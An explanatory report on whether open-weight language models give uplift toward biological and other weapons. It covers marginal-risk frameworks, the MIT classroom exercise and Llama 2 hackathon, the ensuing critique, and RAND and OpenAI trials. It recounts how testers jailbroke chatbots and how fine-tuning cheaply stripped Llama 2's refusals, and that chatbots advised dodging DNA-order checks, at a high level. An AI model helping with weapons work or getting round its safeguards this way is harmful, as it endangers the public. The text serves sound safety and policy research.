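# Open-Weight AI Models and Weapons Development: The Evidence, the News Reports and the Policy Response

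## What open weights change, and what counts as help with a weapon

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training on examples. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it outside the developer's control. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as are DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers run by its developer or a licensed host, and people can reach it only through a service where the company can monitor and block use.

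Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether publishing weights helps people build weapons, especially biological ones. It is fairly well established that the models hold relevant knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, leading systems now match or beat experts on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) of knowledge useful for biological weapons. How much this raises the danger remains very uncertain. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology work at the research organisation RAND, said that capabilities in biology are advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

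### What a developer gives up

The usual term for these models, "open source", is imprecise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and pipeline. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

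When a user of a closed model asks for help with a dangerous virus, the request passes through the company's servers, where staff can log it and a separate filter can block the question or the answer. The company can also close the user's account. If releasing the model turns out to have been a mistake, the company can patch it for everyone at once or take it offline. A user who has a copy of the weights can run the model without going through the company, so none of these controls apply to that copy.

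Of the controls developers lose when they release a model's weights, the ability to withdraw the model is the hardest to restore. Tse and colleagues write that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that reviewed open weights in July 2024, gives the example of Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

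A capable user can also remove a downloaded model's refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In an October 2026 RAND interview about her team's tests of several models, Guerra called this "pretty trivial and low-cost". Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, but the developer of a closed model may notice a jailbreak and fix it.

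Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models, because they need expensive hardware and skilled people. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the misuse risk from frontier open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, which is somewhat reassuring about lone amateurs but not about states. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where people run open models: their own machines, rented general-purpose computers, and dedicated model-hosting services. The hosting services know which models their customers use, and a developer can try to arrange some monitoring with them.

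The features that prevent control of open models are also why people want them. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can examine its internals or adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. Open models are also capable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best of them about a year or less behind the best closed models.

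Developers cannot withdraw open weights after release, which is a reason to test models carefully beforehand. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and looked for them in 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family had been evaluated with all four approaches, and most with none of them.

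### The path to a weapon, and where information sits on it

A biological attack requires someone to form the intent, acquire materials and equipment, produce an agent, test it and release it. Guerra describes much the same sequence in her RAND interview and calls getting information out of a model "one small step" in it.

Many people have much of the skill needed for a biological attack, but very few people want to carry one out, and the two groups barely overlap. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced the worry that a capable AI model could give the skill to people who already want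 to attack.

Attackers have also failed after making a weapon. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent it had made. The toll could have been far higher. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Transformer, says it wasn't because the cult never worked out where and how to release the sarin. So a study that looks only at whether a model can explain production leaves out release, a stage at which a group with money and chemists failed.

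Kapoor and colleagues suggested in early 2024 that access to information might not be a major barrier to developing a weapon, and that stronger defences might lie at later stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts who still hold a similar view, citing the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials and of carrying out complex procedures. But the information needed for laboratory work includes tacit knowledge, the practical sense of what went wrong and what to try next, which people usually learn at the bench. Models now supply some of this knowledge. In one study the report cites, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The study tested written answers rather than laboratory work, but it weakens the argument that a chatbot can only repeat what is in a library.

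Specialised biological tools are AI models trained on biological data that can, for instance, design proteins. Most of them are open-weight. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 such tools. These tools are hard for an untrained person to use. Language models may change that, because an AI agent can operate the tool and explain its output in plain words. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk.

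The main obstacles are different for other weapons. A chemical agent does not multiply or spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much somebody manages to make and deliver. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is getting fissile material, which advice cannot produce. The test scenarios in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reflect this difference (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The chemical and biological scenarios included production, while the nuclear one left it out and followed a smuggler moving material across a border. With conventional weapons, the usual concern is that a state's armed forces might use a model for intelligence work or planning. Because an army has engineers and a budget, it makes sense to compare the model with software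 the army could buy or build anyway.

### Uplift, and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with a model than without it. This definition doesn't specify what the person uses instead of the model. That alternative is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result.

In a hypothetical study, a researcher recruits 300 people who know little biology and asks each to write a plan for the same harmless laboratory procedure. Experts who don't know which group a plan came from mark it workable or unworkable.

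| What each group of 100 could use | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Internet search | 30 |
| An open-weight model | 31 |

Against no help the model adds 26 percentage points, a sixfold increase, and a newspaper could fairly report that AI turns novices into competent planners. Against internet search it adds one point. With groups of this size the standard error of that difference is

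√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points, so the researcher cannot tell a gain of one point from no gain. It would be just as wrong to announce that the model is harmless. The 95% interval runs from roughly −12 to +14 points, and a true gain of ten points would fit these numbers perfectly well. Small trials that find "no significant effect" often leave this much room.

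Search is a reasonable baseline for a person at home with a browser, and Gupta and colleagues include it in their definition, which counts only what a model adds to public tools. But that baseline is changing, because search engines now place text from language models above their results. People also use search engines and language models differently. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing one question to get a synthesis and hunting for the pieces oneself, probably without success.

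Marginal risk applies the same kind of comparison to a release. It is the risk that publishing a model adds beyond what the internet, textbooks and already available models make possible. The framework that most later work builds on comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors. An earlier policy brief by Bommasani and others had already urged people to judge open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records. The 2024 paper turned the advice into six steps, which it adapts from threat modelling in computer security:

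1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven published analyses of misuse, one of them on biosecurity, and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete analysis may still be sound but cannot by itself show an increased risk. The framework's results do not always support openness. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but already considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent.

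Companies that publish or host open models have a stake in which baseline is used. Staff of three of them, Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, helped write the paper, and during NTIA's review, Meta, Microsoft and Databricks urged it to adopt a marginal-risk test. Their involvement is a reason to check which comparison a given author has chosen, but not to reject the idea, which researchers worried about biosecurity also use.

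NTIA adopted the test and made it stricter. To count as marginal, a risk from open weights must exceed each of the risks from closed weights, from non-AI technology or less capable models, and from weights already in circulation. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another.

A developer who compares each new model only with the latest open weights can miss a large gain that builds up over several releases. In the invented case, suppose the model that scored 31 has four successors, each scoring five points higher than the last. Each release looks like a minor change because the gain is smaller than the trial's standard error, but the fourth successor scores 51, which is 21 points above internet search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same objection in general terms. The comparison therefore needs to include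 the fixed baseline as well.

Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might arrive only after its release. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the same review, suggests watching the leading closed models, since open ones are likely to show similar abilities within months or years. Results from closed models can therefore be used to forecast what open models will be able to do, though those forecasts may be wrong.

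### Five questions for any claim

Reports that a model "can help build a weapon" tend to run together several findings that need different evidence.

1. Does the model answer? A refusal reveals nothing about what the model could have said, and an answer from a model without refusals shows only that the safeguard is gone. This is the cheapest thing to test.

2. Is the answer right? Somebody with the relevant expertise has to check. Guerra recalls an early government exercise in which models answered questions about biological attacks usefully, "fluently, and with a lot of confidence". It took a biologist to judge the usefulness, while anybody could have noticed the confidence.

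3. Does it help more than other sources? Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, show how far this can part from the question of accuracy. They analysed attack plans from 527 participants with limited training, some working with a pre-release model and some with internet search alone, and had experts grade the plans without knowing which were which. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist's or better in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological. Only in the radiological domain did the study find what it calls material uplift. Its bar was fairly high: a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. A smaller benefit could have slipped under it. The developers added safeguards for the radiological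 case before wider deployment and report that the model then fell below the bar.

4. Does the help survive in the laboratory? Nobody carried out those plans, for obvious reasons, so the experts' estimates of success are informed guesses. Law and ethics push researchers towards harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and few had put novices at a bench before a laboratory trial reported in 2026.

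5. Would another available model do the same? If an equally capable open model is already on people's disks, a new one adds little. If the only equal is a closed model with filters and account bans, the two match in knowledge and differ in who can use it unwatched, and the release may matter a good deal. The answer also has a date on it. A model that was the most capable open release in January may be unremarkable by June.

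A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the next. A model can answer freely but incorrectly, or give correct information that a search engine would also have found. It can also improve a written plan that then fails in the laboratory. There is much less evidence on the later questions, because collecting it requires human participants, experts' time and sometimes a laboratory.

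### When a study counts as having influenced policy

Evidence that a study or news story influenced policy has to come from a bill, hearing or official paper that names it. Timing is not evidence, because AI bills and hearings are so frequent that almost any study appears close to one.

NTIA's 2024 review, in which the agency advised the government to monitor open weights without mandating restrictions on them, cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in a footnote as presenting a marginal-risk framework. The citation shows that the paper reached the agency, but not that it changed the agency's position, since the same footnote quotes more than a dozen public comments asking for the same marginal-risk test, from civil-society groups as well as the US Chamber of Commerce. A citation can also misstate what a study found, so it is necessary to read what the official text claims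 based on the study. Looking for citations also misses some real influence, because an official who acts on a newspaper story may never mention it.

The February 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA's review, published five months later, both use the phrase "widely available model weights". The paper cites a presidential executive order of October 2023 for that wording, and the same order commissioned the review. The shared phrase is therefore not evidence that the review borrowed from the paper, though the dates alone might suggest it.

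## The 2023 Llama 2 experiment and how it was cited

Two small exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shaped the early argument about chatbots and biological weapons. Researchers from MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the first in a classroom and published it in June 2023. Policy papers soon cited it. In October they published the second, a hackathon in which volunteers questioned Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Neither exercise had a control group with internet access but no chatbot, and much of the later dispute was about what the results mean without one.

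### The classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one hour of a course called Safeguarding the Future. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. Three groups, each of three or four students and instructors without scientific training, tried to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, and its members could also use search engines on their own devices.

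By the end of the hour the chatbots had suggested four viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols and given advice on suppliers, including how a buyer might avoid some of the checks on orders. They gave most of these answers without refusing. Two groups used jailbreaks they had found online to get past the occasional refusal, and the third group had no refusals.

The students had access mostly to closed models, namely GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard, along with some open ones such as FreedomGPT. Soice and colleagues do not report which chatbot gave which answer, so readers cannot tell what the open models contributed. The exercise does show that chatbots in mid-2023 had weak safeguards, which can be established without a control group, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of publishing weights.

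The team described the study as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records and based the paper on what each group reported at the end. The exercise involved no laboratory work. The team also wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", though they attributed this mainly to the lack of publicly known viruses likely to cause one. In the abstract, they made a much bolder prediction that language models will make such viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. They proposed independent testing before release, removing dangerous papers from training data, and screening DNA orders, none of which is a restriction on open weights.

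### The hackathon

Four months later the group studied open weights directly. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, asked what would happen if a developer released a future model that was very capable and very well safeguarded. No such model existed, so they simulated one. A perfectly safeguarded model would refuse every openly malicious request, and Llama 2 already refused most of those, so they told participants to state their (pretended) murderous intentions in every prompt. The ordinary Llama 2's refusals represented the future model's safeguards, and an altered copy represented the same model after somebody had removed them.

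The team recruited 17 people from the Boston area through professional networks. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in viruses. Participants had between one and three hours to work out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which scientists had reconstructed in 2005. The team chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity from its modern descendants, and estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

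The experiment used two versions of Llama-2-70B, at the time the largest language model with public weights. "Base" was Meta's own chat version, with its refusals left in place. "Spicy" was built from Spicyboros, a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything. The researchers trained it further on published virology papers. Participants could question both versions and search the web for papers the models mentioned.

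Removing the refusals was cheap and quick. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of creating Spicyboros at $200, and their own virology training cost about $20. They estimate that renting the computers to train Llama-2-70B from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million, which is 15,000 to 30,000 times the cost of Spicyboros. Uncensored copies of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared within two days of Meta's release.

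To score the results, the team privately mapped several ways to obtain the virus and listed the key information each required. They searched the participants' chat logs for those items. No participant obtained everything needed for any route, although one came very close. Several participants concluded that a person with suitable laboratory skills could obtain the virus. The Base model almost always refused to help, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found the Spicy model much more helpful.

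Whenever participants had missed an item, the researchers asked the Spicy model for it and always got it. They report that the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". That is a demanding condition, because participants lost a lot of time to invented citations and false facts, and a person who can spot these at a glance probably needs the model less.

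### What the design could establish

The paper's finding about safeguards is solid. After developers train a model to refuse and publish it, strangers can undo that training within days for little money. The existence and price of Spicyboros were enough to show this without a hackathon, and Gopal and colleagues cite two other groups who had already removed Llama 2's refusals. They also found that the Base model contained the same information and would provide it after a laborious jailbreak. The contrast between Base and Spicy therefore measures how readily each version answered, not how much information either could provide beyond what a library holds.

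The hackathon could not show whether Llama 2 helped participants find more than they would have found with the internet alone, because every participant had both models and a web browser. The researchers had also built the checklist from information already in online resources and scientific publications, which made the model's contribution even harder to isolate. If half the participants ticked off an item, an internet-only group might have done far worse, or just as well.

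Splitting the same 17 people into two groups would hardly have helped. With eight in one group and nine in the other, and about half of each finding a given item, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 / 8 + 0.25 / 9) ≈ 0.24,

or 24 percentage points. The gap between the groups would have had to be nearly 50 points before anyone could distinguish it from chance. A useful control needed a bigger experiment as well as a second group.

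Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They wrote that models make it quicker to understand information and judge what is feasible, and that this ease affects behaviour. They said they were not claiming that models hold information people can't get elsewhere. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure whether models were quicker or easier to use than other sources.

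The researchers wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." They asked lawmakers to make developers who publish weights, or fail to keep them secure, liable for any catastrophe above a set level of deaths or economic damage, whoever caused it. Developers would have to insure against this liability, much as owners of nuclear plants do, and premiums would rise with a model's biological abilities.

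DailyAI's *Could releasing LLM weights lead to the next pandemic?* wrongly credits the researchers with making Spicyboros. The mistake is understandable, because the abstract they first circulated described a version "that we tuned to remove safeguards", while the revised paper credits other developers. The error matters a little because the true account is more worrying, since anybody could already download the altered model before the study began.

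### From the classroom to the policy papers

Policy writers relied on the June exercise more than its design justified. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced this most thoroughly in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay posted in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in one prominent policy paper.

That policy paper is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They wrote that language models "may therefore reduce the human expertise required" for dual-use research, and gave the example of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They cited two references for this, one of which, according to 1a3orn, is the classroom exercise. The students in that exercise asked questions for an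 hour and did no research, so it can illustrate the worry but can't show that anyone needed less expertise.

The other reference, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), is an overview without experiments. It leaves open whether current models teach dual-use topics better than a search engine, but points out that a model can combine sources and raise issues a beginner would not know to ask about. According to 1a3orn, one of its four arguments about language models is mostly a mention of the classroom exercise. The two references therefore look like independent support, although this one partly depends on the other.

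Seger and colleagues cite the same two sources again in their recommendations, where they say that models too dangerous to release openly might include those that can "materially assist" the development of biological and chemical weapons. This use is easier to defend because they describe a kind of model without claiming that one exists, and they add in a footnote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky". A reader who skips the footnote could easily mistake the references for evidence that such models already existed.

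The citation in a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, is harder to excuse. As 1a3orn quotes it, the paper states that "AIs will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". It then cites the classroom exercise for the claim that general-purpose models can provide step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. The students received links to protocols that scientists had written and, according to Soice and colleagues, had no time to ask a chatbot to walk them through one. The paper therefore presents links to existing instructions as instructions from the model. It also states a forecast as fact, although the forecast in the original abstract was nearly as confident.

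Claims about closed models changed in a similar way. Seger and colleagues report that a tester used GPT-4 to find the formula for a new molecule and order it to their house. 1a3orn checked OpenAI's documentation and found that the tester had given GPT-4 four extra tools, including a search of the chemical literature and a synthesis planner, and that the molecule resembled a cancer drug. Anyone who could build that system probably wouldn't have needed GPT-4 to order a chemical.

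The strongest evidence in the policy paper came from Anthropic. After more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts, the company said that models without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with the internet alone. It called the effect probably small at the time but growing fast. Amodei, its chief executive, told Congress much the same. Anthropic at least made the right comparison, but it published neither the data nor the method, so outsiders could not check the claim.

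The hackathon paper came out after the policy paper and cites it for the point that nobody can stop third parties from removing safeguards. It also cites the classroom exercise for the suggestion that people without laboratory training might obtain viruses with a model's help. By the end of 2023, at least four advocacy or research papers appeared to agree, but they were based on little experimental evidence. Their citations show how the exercise entered the policy argument, but they don't show that any government acted on it.

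### The critique and the replies

1a3orn sets two conditions for counting open models as a biological danger. The models must give people information that other sources do not easily provide, which is the idea of marginal risk, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn concludes that neither the policy paper's citations nor the hackathon showed that the first condition was met, and that the field was "more advocacy than science".

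It also parodies the hackathon paper by supposing that internet search had not been invented until 2020. Researchers could then, it argues, have written the same paper about Google, with the same argument that ease and apparent feasibility affect behaviour, and few people would have concluded that search engines should be illegal.

One of the hackathon paper's authors replied at length below the essay and conceded its central point. The author agreed that a group with only Google would have made the study much more rigorous, said the team had considered one and decided against it, and acknowledged that the paper does not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. The author also accepted that the team could have argued for its view of future models without running a hackathon. The team ran it partly to communicate with policy audiences, who often find it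 unclear how a model could help a beginner.

The author defended the forecast, arguing that a language model is useful because it works as a cheap expert who can answer follow-up questions, much as a senior student helps a new one in a laboratory. In the reply, the author asked sceptics whether they would bet that such models will have no effect on drug research within three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different. This is a good argument, and later results give it some support. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models substantially improved novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer.

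In the same exchange, 1a3orn identified a weakness in the tutoring argument. Its examples of useful help were ordinary laboratory questions, such as how to check that an experiment had worked. Closed models also answer these, because nearly everyone who asks such questions has an innocent purpose. If most of the help comes from innocent questions, keeping weights private blocks only the rest, and nobody in the exchange had measured how much that was. A closed service can monitor for suspicious patterns across many questions, but the hackathon did not test this.

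Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had attacked a position nobody held. The policy paper did not propose banning existing models, and its recommendations covered risk assessment, alternatives to open release and government oversight where the stakes are high. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but maintained that the policy paper described distant dangers and asked for action soon. People on the other side blurred this difference too. One commenter reported that an author of the hackathon paper had claimed that week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth, which other people in AI safety disputed.

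The hackathon paper changed during the argument. The first version said that releasing the weights of well-safeguarded future models would "inevitably" spread the knowledge needed for weapons of mass destruction. The revised version, posted on 1 November, limits this claim to "sufficiently powerful" models. It also adds that the training on virology papers had not noticeably improved the Spicy model. 1a3orn complained that this addition answered a criticism without giving evidence. A co-author explained online that the team had compared the Spicy model with a jailbroken Base model and found that they revealed about the same amount. This explanation is plausible, but it should have been in the paper.

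The essay is weakest on motive. 1a3orn showed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had supported most of the organisations in the citation chain, and suggested that the funder may have got the science it wanted. Commenters replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to biological weapons. A researcher at another funded organisation said they had never known the funder to ask for a particular result. Shared funding is a good reason to want independent replication, but it isn't evidence that anybody arranged the findings.

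1a3orn had also chosen the policy paper as representative partly because four AI policy experts had praised it, but all four turned out to have co-written it. This weakens the essay's verdict on the whole field, though not its reading of the individual citations, which is its main contribution.

The disagreement over secrecy was harder to resolve. A SecureBio employee pointed out that people in biosecurity often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, and the hackathon team withheld its checklist and most of its chat logs. 1a3orn answered that anyone who asks for laws on the basis of secret information has to be beyond reproach in everything they do show. Both have a point, but secrecy can't explain the missing control group, because the team could have reported how many checklist items an internet-only group found without naming them.

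Supporters of the liability proposal saw it as a moderate alternative to a ban, since a harmless model would be cheap to insure. 1a3orn thought it would work as a ban in practice, and argued that a similar rule for software in 1995 would have prevented most open-source programs from appearing. The outcome depends on whether insurers could price such a rare and large risk, and neither side showed whether they could.

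Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but was not an author of the study, gave perhaps the fairest assessment. In *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that his colleagues had not decided which of two claims they were making: that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards, or that models without safeguards already help people towards a pandemic. He thought they had demonstrated the first "pretty well", but he wanted a comparison group with no language model to test the second. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, while a prediction market on the question put the chance of that at only 17%. After a handful of searches, 1a3orn believed that most of the alarming information in the classroom exercise was easy to find online.

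These were guesses by informed people who disagreed, and neither Llama 2 study could show who was right. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a repost of the essay on another forum, noted that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already writing up an experiment with the missing comparison between teams that planned attacks with internet search alone and teams that also had a language model.

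## RAND's two reports on attack planning, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, RAND's Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest released preliminary observations from their experiment, describing how chatbots responded to people posing as terrorists. Their January 2024 report compared teams that had a chatbot with teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference between the teams' plans. The Llama 2 hackathon had not included such a comparison. Six days after RAND announced its result, OpenAI published a larger trial, and people drew opposite conclusions from that trial.

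### The October report and its headlines

The October report claimed very little. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, said that AI "can generate concerning text" and left the text's practical effect to future research. RAND gave two examples in its newsletter the next day. In one, the teams asked a model about obtaining and spreading plague. In the other, they asked for a cover story for acquiring the bacterium that causes botulism. The newsletter added that it "remains to be seen" whether models pose a threat beyond the harmful information already online.

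Some outlets dropped that caveat or made claims that went well beyond it. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) said that jailbroken chatbots can give "in-depth, accurate instructions" for such attacks, and that the experts had questioned an "uncensored" model. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AIs could help plan biological attacks, research finds* had a milder title but mixed up the two examples, reporting that chatbots advised on disguising purchases of anthrax, smallpox and plague, when the cover story concerned botulism.

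Other articles were more careful. Fischer-Lauder (2023), in *How AI Could Help Plan and Execute a Biological Attack*, put the main qualification in the subheading, that the AI had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon. Fast Company Middle East made the same point, but added that filling gaps in an attacker's knowledge "could be all the help they need", which the experiment had not yet tested.

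*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the full report, includes both examples, or conversations very like them, dated August 2023. By the time it was published, the researchers had compared the answers with public sources and found similar material on public health websites and in academic journals. They also reported that the models had safeguards and that the plague conversation had required a jailbreak, so "uncensored" was the wrong word, at least for the models in the finished study.

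### Twelve teams and four scenarios

The main comparison involved twelve teams of three. RAND wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and gave each seven weeks to write an attack plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

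RAND's test was a much more serious effort than a one-hour classroom exercise. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. All the teams received a short guide to using chatbots that included advice on jailbreaks. RAND kept the models' names secret so that single examples would not give a misleading impression of a particular product. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether either model had open weights.

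Eight experts graded the plans, four on biology and four on security. They used a nine-point scale on which 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. They scored the plans, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again. Because an attack needs both sound biology and sound operations, RAND combined the biology and operations scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. One team scored 4.50 on operations but only 1.25 on biology. Its combined score was √(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

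| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams using LLM A, the model with the better average, scored higher in two scenarios and lower in two. They scored 0.88 points higher on operations and 0.50 points lower on biology, but neither difference was significant.

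The teams' accounts suggest why the chatbots helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team said it "defaulted to using Google instead". Teams found it easier to get answers from LLM B, but they had to check them. One team using LLM B praised it for providing what they needed, but received the lowest score of the twelve.

RAND added three more teams to the third scenario, and their results varied far more than those of the main groups. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, even with a chatbot. A team skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. According to the chat logs and interviews, its biology came mostly from diligent reading of published research on modifying pathogens, and it did not rely on the model for its central tactics. Only four experts graded its plan,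 which did not go through the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

### What the null result leaves open

With four teams on one side and eight on the other, the exercise could detect only large effects. Mouton and colleagues report a t-value of −0.49, the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.22 / 0.49 ≈ 0.45 points. The 95% interval is then roughly

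−0.22 ± 2.2 × 0.45, or −1.2 to +0.8.

The experiment could not rule out that the chatbots made plans more than a point worse or nearly a point better.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample could only have detected a change of about 1.0 point or more. Strictly, that is the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, and the study would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. They also estimate that confirming a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The usual formula, (1.96 / 0.49)², gives about sixteen times, or nearly 200 teams.

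The p-value therefore can't support the researchers' conclusion that attack planning was beyond the models of summer 2023. Better evidence is that no team's plan reached the satisfactory range and that the chat logs contained no critical information that gave the chatbot teams a meaningful advantage. These findings suggest that neither model could help a team produce a workable plan, though they don't rule out a modest improvement to a bad one. The researchers also considered that their volunteers might be poor stand-ins for real attackers, in which case the exercise might have missed a real danger.

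RAND's publicity made a stronger claim than its report. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the publicity's conclusion that chatbots "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by a non-state attacker. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the experiment tested only planning. The report says that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

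### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody would learn a complete route to any one weapon.

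The experts with GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. Graders from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers on ten-point scales without knowing which came from people with a model.

| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (were the key steps there?) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (was the necessary detail there?) | +0.82 | +0.41 |

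People with GPT-4 did not finish faster, find the tasks easier or come up with more original methods. OpenAI suspected that part of the gain in completeness was an artefact, because a chatbot writes everything down while a person using a search engine may leave out details they have found. It called the overall gain "at most a mild uplift" and reported no statistically significant differences.

The scoring may also have hidden some differences in what participants knew. If a participant missed an early step, the graders gave no credit for later steps that depended on it. As Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

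### The dispute over the threshold

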